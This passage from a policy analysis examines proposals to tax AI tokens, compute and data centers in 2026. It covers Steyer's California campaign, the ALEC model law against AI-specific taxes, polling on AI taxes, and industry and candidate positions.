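Ginn argues in *Build the cloud here, or China will there* that China will gain the advantage if the United States does not build data centers. The Heritage Foundation's *Slowing Data Center Construction Signals the Need for Pro-Growth Reforms* says China has invested $6.1 billion in data centers at home and plans to invest more. That is less than 1 percent of the roughly $700 billion that Wyden's staff expect the largest American companies to spend this year. The Chinese figure probably leaves out much private investment, which would make the real gap smaller, but it is still weak evidence that China is about to overtake the United States.

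Companies that move a data center out of Ohio don't usually move it to China. An American company that builds in Brazil or the United Arab Emirates, two of the alternatives ITIF names, still owns the chips and models, but the US government has less control over the site in a crisis.

China benefits more directly if American developers have less money for training or lose customers abroad. An Indonesian bank choosing between an American and a Chinese model might decide based on a price difference of a few percent. A tax on American data centers could raise the American model's price for the bank, while a tax on American customers would not. Under either tax, American developers might earn less and have less to reinvest.

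Trammell and Patel, who favor taxing capital, give a better reason to worry about foreign competition. Once robots can build more robots, the country that attracts the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined. It could then threaten any country that tried to punish it for keeping taxes low. They imagine an investor with equal capital in two countries who puts all new money into the one with lower taxes. That country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other in about a decade if capital earned 5 percent a year, and in a year or less if it earned 100 percent. A 2 percent tax would probably do little to help China at today's growth rates, but the danger could increase quickly if growth accelerated that much.

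### Taxing profits instead

Lautz and colleagues would let data centers deduct their investment costs like any other business and then tax their profits. They object both to singling out one technology and to taxing receipts. Michel (*Senator Wyden's AI Tax*, 2026) adds a 3 percent receipts tax to the existing taxes on a model data center with a 10 percent profit margin. In four of the 12 places he compares, the total tax exceeds the data center's profit. He also objects that the tax would fall on investors before anyone knew whether their investment would succeed.

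These calculations assume that operators cannot raise their prices. If all American operators owed the tax, many could pass part of it on to their customers through higher prices. Critics can fairly warn that the tax would ruin operators or that it would raise prices for users, but operators do not bear any part of the tax that they pass on.

Neutral treatment is also hard to define. Writing for the National Taxpayers Union, which favors lower taxes, Walczak argues that a sales tax exemption for data center equipment is ordinary tax policy, because sales tax should not apply to things businesses buy to produce something else. The CBPP, a think tank focused on low-income Americans, counts the same exemptions as subsidies and finds that 40 states subsidize data centers in some way. Walczak's principle is better, but states apply it unevenly, since the furniture retailer still pays sales tax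 on its office computers.

ITIF would raise any extra money by improving consumption taxes and closing poorly designed tax breaks. It also points out that the Windfall Trust, an opposing nonprofit that warns about AI shrinking the tax base, receives money from the Future of Life Institute, which led a 2023 call to pause AI development. That funding and CCIA's ties to the technology industry are useful context, but they don't refute either group's arguments about taxes.

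Wyden's staff describe their data center tax as an addition to policies such as a higher corporate income tax rate. If revenue is the only aim, taxing profits would probably do less damage than taxing receipts. But taxing the AI company's profits would not do what Johnson wants, because it would barely change what the retailer pays to have its emails answered, and the clerks would be just as easy to replace.

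## Compute taxation in the 2026 election campaigns

Economists argue over whether to tax AI profits, tokens or data centers, but candidates in 2026 rarely discussed that choice. Those who wanted to tax AI talked mostly about how they would spend the money. Tom Steyer, a billionaire climate activist and former hedge fund manager, made a token tax part of his campaign for governor of California.

### Steyer's campaign in California

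Tom Steyer, a Democrat, released a four-page technology plan on March 4. He was the first of the race's front-runners to give details on AI, according to DiFeliciantonio and Katzenberger (2026), *Tom Steyer’s tech and AI plan*. He proposed taxing businesses for using AI and putting the money into a state investment fund, the Golden State Sovereign Wealth Fund. Technology companies would also pay for their data centers' energy and the grid upgrades those centers require, according to his campaign's press release, *Steyer Unveils AI Plan to Lead the Future, Protect Working Families*.

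On March 31 Steyer presented the idea to about 100 people in San Diego. He told them that AI lets a machine do the thinking of a huge workforce "and then delivers their salaries to the person who owns the computer", according to Gizmodo's *This California Billionaire Wants to Tax AI Tokens*. By then he was proposing on his website a token tax of "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data processed by Big Tech". Steyer said the details would need negotiation.

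Gizmodo traces the idea to Amodei, and Steyer told the crowd that some leaders of the biggest AI companies thought his proposal was fair. But Amodei suggested a tax set as a percentage of revenue, while Steyer didn't specify the unit to be taxed or the rate. The rate would have to be as low as 0.00004 cents per token to match a 10 percent tax on the furniture retailer's tokens.

In May, Tom Steyer added a promise that every Californian affected by AI could still get a good job with benefits. His campaign's *A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era* (2026) would use part of the token tax to pay for work such as modernizing the electrical grid, building housing and preventing wildfires. A new AI Worker Protection Administration would manage the investments and adopt rules to protect workers. In August, Casar proposed a federal agency with nearly the same name.

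The plan includes no tax rate or budget, and it does not explain how workers would show that AI had affected them. The accompanying press release from Steyer's campaign, *Tom Steyer Unveils “A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era” Plan*, promised investments that would create "hundreds of thousands" of jobs. Paying 200,000 people $80,000 each would cost $16 billion a year. If national AI sales are $100 billion, a 10 percent tax on all of them would raise $10 billion, and California could tax only its share. Some of the jobs might be in private companies that needed only a partial subsidy, but a modest token tax still could not have paid for most of the promised jobs.

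The wealth fund would widen that gap if it saved the money. If the tax raised $1 billion a year and the state spent it immediately, it would pay for 12,500 jobs at $80,000 each. If the state instead invested the money and spent 5 percent of the fund each year, the first billion would pay for 625 jobs. If the fund's returns only matched that 5 percent, it would need 20 years of deposits to support 12,500 jobs. Steyer described the fund as an ownership stake in AI's gains, which suggests saving, but he also promised to spend the tax on jobs, schools, health care and possibly cash dividends.

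Steyer could not have enacted the tax alone and promised to ask voters to approve it. California voters can pass a state tax with a simple majority, while the legislature needs a two-thirds vote to raise one. The new governor would take office in January 2027, so the vote would probably have come in 2028 unless the state held a special election.

Steyer finished third in the June 2 primary, behind the Democrat Xavier Becerra and the Republican Steve Hilton, according to Nieves (2026), in *Q&A*. California sends the top two candidates to the November election regardless of party, so Steyer did not advance.

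The result is weak evidence of voters' views on the tax, because they had many other reasons to support or oppose Steyer. He also promised to break up utility "oligarchies" and take on oil companies, and he endorsed a one-time tax on billionaires. Fortune (2026) reported in April that he was spending nearly 30 times as much on advertisements as his nearest Democratic opponent, and that rivals accused him of trying to buy the election. His hedge fund's old investments also hurt him. Three protesters interrupted the San Diego event over the fund's past stake in a private prison company that runs an immigration detention center.

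Steyer's token tax and very large advertising budget were not enough to win the primary. His campaign had attacked Becerra for having "no plan to tax AI companies", and Becerra beat him, which suggests that a Democrat did not need such a tax to do well. But Californians never voted on the tax itself, and a candidate with less money and a different past might have done better or worse with the same proposal.

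### Other Democrats and the data center issue

Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator running for the US Senate, proposed a token tax on commercial uses of AI to fund apprenticeships, Roll Call reports. It would have taxed a furniture retailer's tokens but not a family's chatbot subscription. Korinek and Lockwood recommend the reverse for raising revenue. Her design makes more sense as a way to collect from companies that replace workers with AI.

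Members of Congress also joined the campaign debate with the proposals described earlier. An aide to Wyden told Roll Call in June that the senator was interested in using a tax on technology companies to protect the wages of people who lose their jobs to AI. Senator Warren's office (2026) said she wanted to spend the revenue on universal health care, free education and a jobs guarantee, among other things.

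More campaign advertisements were about data centers than about tokens. In Pennsylvania, the Democrat Paige Cognetti, challenging the Republican congressman Rob Bresnahan, ran an ad that compared data center builders to companies that had "left us with their mess to clean up". *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) attributes voters' anger to rising utility bills as well as fear for jobs. Axios cites a Fox News poll in which 70 percent of voters opposed an AI data center in their community, and reports that many candidates in both parties quickly embraced a pause on construction.

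That anger gives voters more reason to support some AI taxes than others. A homeowner who objects to a nearby data center gets little from a token tax that pays for apprenticeships elsewhere. A tax on data center electricity, such as Salinas's, could pay for local infrastructure. But voters who want to stop a data center may not be satisfied with taxing it, and a town that comes to depend on the revenue has a reason to approve another data center.

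The November election was also a poor test of voters' support for the tax. Three of its main advocates in the Senate did not face voters, because Sanders and Warren had won six-year terms in 2024 and Wyden's seat is not up until 2028. Steyer was already out of his race.

### Republicans and the ALEC model law

Michel (2026) claims in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* that Republicans have come to like taxing AI. His two examples are President Trump's remark in June that AI companies should give "something back to the public" and Josh Hawley, a senator from Missouri who has long criticized those companies.

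Both examples are weaker than Michel suggests. Trump's words do not specify a tax, and members of his administration were then discussing government stakes in AI companies, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). A stake can give the public a share of the gains without raising the price of AI. The government might also pay for its shares, whereas Sanders would take half of a company's stock as a tax.

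Hawley told Roll Call that the push to tax AI companies was "not bad" and that Congress should "think about other ways" to make the companies serve the public. He was more definite in demanding a say for workers in how companies adopt AI, a say for towns over data centers, and protection from higher electricity rates.

Mike Rounds of South Dakota, a Republican who helps lead the Senate's AI caucus, opposed a tax. "If you start to tax it, you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere," he said. He wanted decisions about AI made in the United States rather than in China. His objection, like other warnings about offshoring, applies less to a tax on sales to American customers.

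Some conservatives tried to block taxes on computing before most voters had heard of the idea. In July 2025, ten months before the Journal's article, the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) adopted a model law against taxes that single out AI. ALEC brings together businesses and mostly conservative state legislators to write bills that the legislators can introduce in their own states. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance drafted the law and published the text in *Taxing Bias* (2025).

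The law would prohibit any tax "levied specifically on the computing power" that companies use to develop or run AI. It would also bar states from taxing AI subscriptions more heavily than comparable software, or taxing income from AI differently from income from other digital services. A separate rule would bar states from classifying AI as a telecommunications service unless they treated similar software the same way.

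Steyer's token tax would clearly break these rules, but a general sales tax on software would not, even if AI companies paid much of it. Virginia's tax on data center electricity would probably be allowed too, because it applies whether the servers run a chatbot or store photographs. If Virginia taxed only the electricity that AI uses, the tax would be vulnerable, since the law counts energy consumption as one measure of computing power.

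The drafters say tax policy should be neutral toward AI, but most of the law's prohibitions apply to extra taxes on AI, not to tax breaks for it. A state could not put an extra tax on AI subscriptions, yet it could keep exempting data centers from the sales tax that a furniture retailer pays on its computers. Critics such as Ginn and Lincicome, who oppose both kinds of special treatment, would also end the tax breaks for data centers.

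The model law has no force until a state passes it, and a later legislature could repeal it. It also cannot stop a federal tax. It contains only a statement that Congress should ban such taxes, so Casar's bill could become law even if all 50 states adopted ALEC's model law.

### What pollsters asked

Polls in 2026 generally found majorities for taxing AI, but support depended on what the tax was and what it would pay for. Ramzanali cites two polls. In October, Impact Research and other pollsters surveyed registered voters in presidential battleground states for Project 270 and found that 64 percent supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In June, a Justice Research Group poll sponsored by Working Families Power, a progressive organizing group, found that 69 percent of working-class voters favored taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to fund support for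 workers.

Neither result measures support for a compute tax. A voter who agreed with Project 270's idea could have been thinking of a higher corporate income tax or a tax on billionaires. The idea also groups AI companies with big technology companies, which many people already disliked for other reasons. The Working Families Power question is about a tax on employers who automate. Under that tax, a technology company that replaced no workers would owe nothing, even if it used far more computing than a large retailer that owed the tax for replacing its clerks.

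The Working Families Power sample was also limited to one group, working-class voters. It included 2,511 registered voters, with extra interviews in swing districts. According to The New Republic, the pollsters defined "working class" by income, education, type of work, homeownership and whether people had savings to fall back on if they lost a job. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 2 points, but the result is weak evidence about better-off voters, who might see the tax differently.

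Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports that the tax was the least popular policy in the poll, with 69 percent support. Free training or education for displaced workers had 84 percent, and requiring companies to share AI's productivity gains with employees had 79 percent. The tax's result is still strong, since people tend to like a benefit more than the tax that pays for it. But campaigning on the tax has a drawback, because a candidate could offer the training and stay vague about how to fund it.

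Voters' support for taxing AI companies depends on how the money would be used. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found in July that 74 percent of voters supported such a tax to train displaced workers or to create jobs. Support was 70 percent for expanding unemployment insurance and 59 percent for a universal basic income. The 15-point gap between jobs and a basic income favors Casar's plan over Yang's.

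Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports a contrasting result. In that July survey, 65 percent of respondents, including 62 percent of Republicans, wanted everyone to receive a direct financial benefit. The most popular method was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits, though the youngest respondents preferred public ownership and investment in training to cash. The two surveys probably differ because Just Capital asked how to share AI's wealth, which makes a payment to everyone sound natural, while Data for Progress asked about particular programs.

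Sanders's much larger tax was popular as well. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a survey in which 69 percent supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund. If voters were weighing the size of each tax, Sanders's should have been less popular than a new tax of unspecified size. The similar figures suggest that many people were expressing a general wish for AI companies to pay more.

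Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) includes the survey question that comes closest to asking about a compute tax. From June 3 to 8, Verasight gave 1,000 adults a list of policies and asked them to check all the ones they would ask state or federal policymakers to adopt. The most popular choice, at 39.9 percent, was taxing AI companies and data centers to pay people a dividend. Only 8.7 percent chose doing nothing.

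Data centers supply the computing, so this question is closer to the Journal's first design than the others are. But it combines two possible taxpayers with a cash payment, and some respondents may have checked it only for the dividend. The roughly 60 percent who did not check it, compared with the 39.9 percent who did, did not necessarily oppose the tax. They may have had no opinion or cared more about another item on the long list.

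| Poll | Who answered | What they were offered | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project 270, October | Registered voters in battleground states | New taxes on AI and big technology companies | 64 percent |
| Working Families Power, June | 2,511 working-class registered voters | A tax on large corporations that replace workers with AI, to support workers | 69 percent |
| Data for Progress, July | Voters | A tax on AI companies to fund job training | 74 percent |
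| Data for Progress, July | Voters | A tax on AI companies to fund a basic income | 59 percent |
| Survey reported by Stanciuc, July | Americans | Transfer of half of AI companies' stock to a public fund | 69 percent |
| Verasight, June | 1,000 adults | A tax on AI companies and data centers to pay a dividend, as one choice on a list | 39.9 percent |

None of these descriptions mentions that customers might pay more for AI, or that a hospital would owe the tax too. The Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP) used a more demanding method in *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026). It tested 79 policies, including taxes specific to AI, and gave respondents arguments for and against. It concluded that Americans are anxious about economic disruption but have reached no consensus on what to do about it. This conclusion is more cautious than the majorities in the table suggest, even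 though CSAIP wants AI's gains shared widely.

### AI companies, investors and their money

Several people in the industry said they would accept a tax, but they meant different taxes. On the retailer's $20 of daily tokens, Amodei's 3 percent of revenue would come to 60 cents, the 10 percent Weinberg offered to pay on DuckDuckGo's token use would come to $2, and Cuban's fixed charge could reach almost $2.50. Osmonbekov reports that Amodei wanted the money "redistributed in some way".

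In his January essay, Amodei went beyond the practical case for a tax and also made a moral case, writing that the "extreme levels of inequality" he expected would justify stronger taxes "on basic moral grounds". Weinberg's offer is notable because he spoke as a buyer of AI, and most buyers have no reason to volunteer to pay more.

OpenAI and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla favored a broader shift from taxing wages to taxing capital. That would spare ordinary AI users a charge on each token but cost investors more. In a June commentary in Fortune, the Tax Foundation pointed out that although AI companies' shares have risen enormously, the government collects capital gains tax only when investors sell. A founder who keeps shares that have risen by $1 billion owes no tax on that gain that year.

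The same commentary called taxes on tokens or compute "counterproductive" because they penalize companies for adopting new technology. It added that better technology had historically let governments replace narrow taxes with broad ones on income or consumption, and that an AI tax would reverse this.

In late May, Sam Altman said the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely, Roll Call reports. That remark weakened the argument that Congress urgently needs a tax to replace lost wages. A few weeks later, he agreed with Sanders that the public should have a stake in AI companies. The two positions are compatible, since people can want a share of AI's profits even if they keep their jobs.

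Allies of AI companies were meanwhile spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that supports the industry, entered 2026 with $70 million, according to figures from the advocacy group Demand Progress that Common Dreams published in August. Four of the five candidates who had benefited most from the committee's money were Democrats.

| Candidate | Party and state | Spending in support | Result reported by August |
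|---|---|---|---|
| Jesse Jackson Jr. | Democrat, Illinois | Over $1 million | Lost the primary |
| Melissa Bean | Democrat, Illinois | Over $1 million | Won the primary |
| Ben McAdams | Democrat, Utah | Over $1 million | Not given |
| Ritchie Torres | Democrat, New York | Over $1 million | Not given |
| James Kingston | Republican, Georgia | Over $960,000 | Won the primary |

The choice of candidates makes sense for an industry that wants to influence the party proposing most of the taxes, but it does not show that the committee was fighting a tax in particular. Casar said the donors were "lobbying for no regulation", which is a much broader aim. Demand Progress's political arm supports Casar's bill, so the group is not neutral either.

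When he introduced that bill, Casar urged Democrats to refuse the industry's support, predicting that its donors would soon be "as toxic as AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobbying group whose spending had divided the party. Two months later, Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported a poll in which voters in key states already considered AI campaign money more toxic than AIPAC's. If candidates believe such polls, the industry's money could make them more eager to promise a tax, though voters who dislike a donor may not know or care how a candidate would tax tokens.

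### Looking toward 2028

Gavin Newsom, California's governor and a likely presidential candidate, expects resentment of billionaires and AI-driven automation to dominate both the 2026 and 2028 elections. "The pitchforks [are] here, they're not just coming," he said in May, according to Axios. He nevertheless opposed the tax on billionaires that Steyer endorsed.

Other Democrats considering a campaign began with broad statements about AI. Pete Buttigieg, the former transportation secretary, called for "a new social contract", and Representative Ro Khanna set out seven principles for new technology. Axios found the party's 2028 hopefuls more cautious about pausing data center construction than many candidates running in 2026. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, warned that Vice President JD Vance could take up the issue first.

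Kentucky Governor Andy Beshear said data center developers should pay for all of their power, win the community's acceptance and pay their "fair share of taxes", a position Axios described as quickly becoming the Democratic playbook. A candidate can promise this without proposing a tax on tokens or computing, since ending a state's sales tax exemption for data centers would also make developers pay more.
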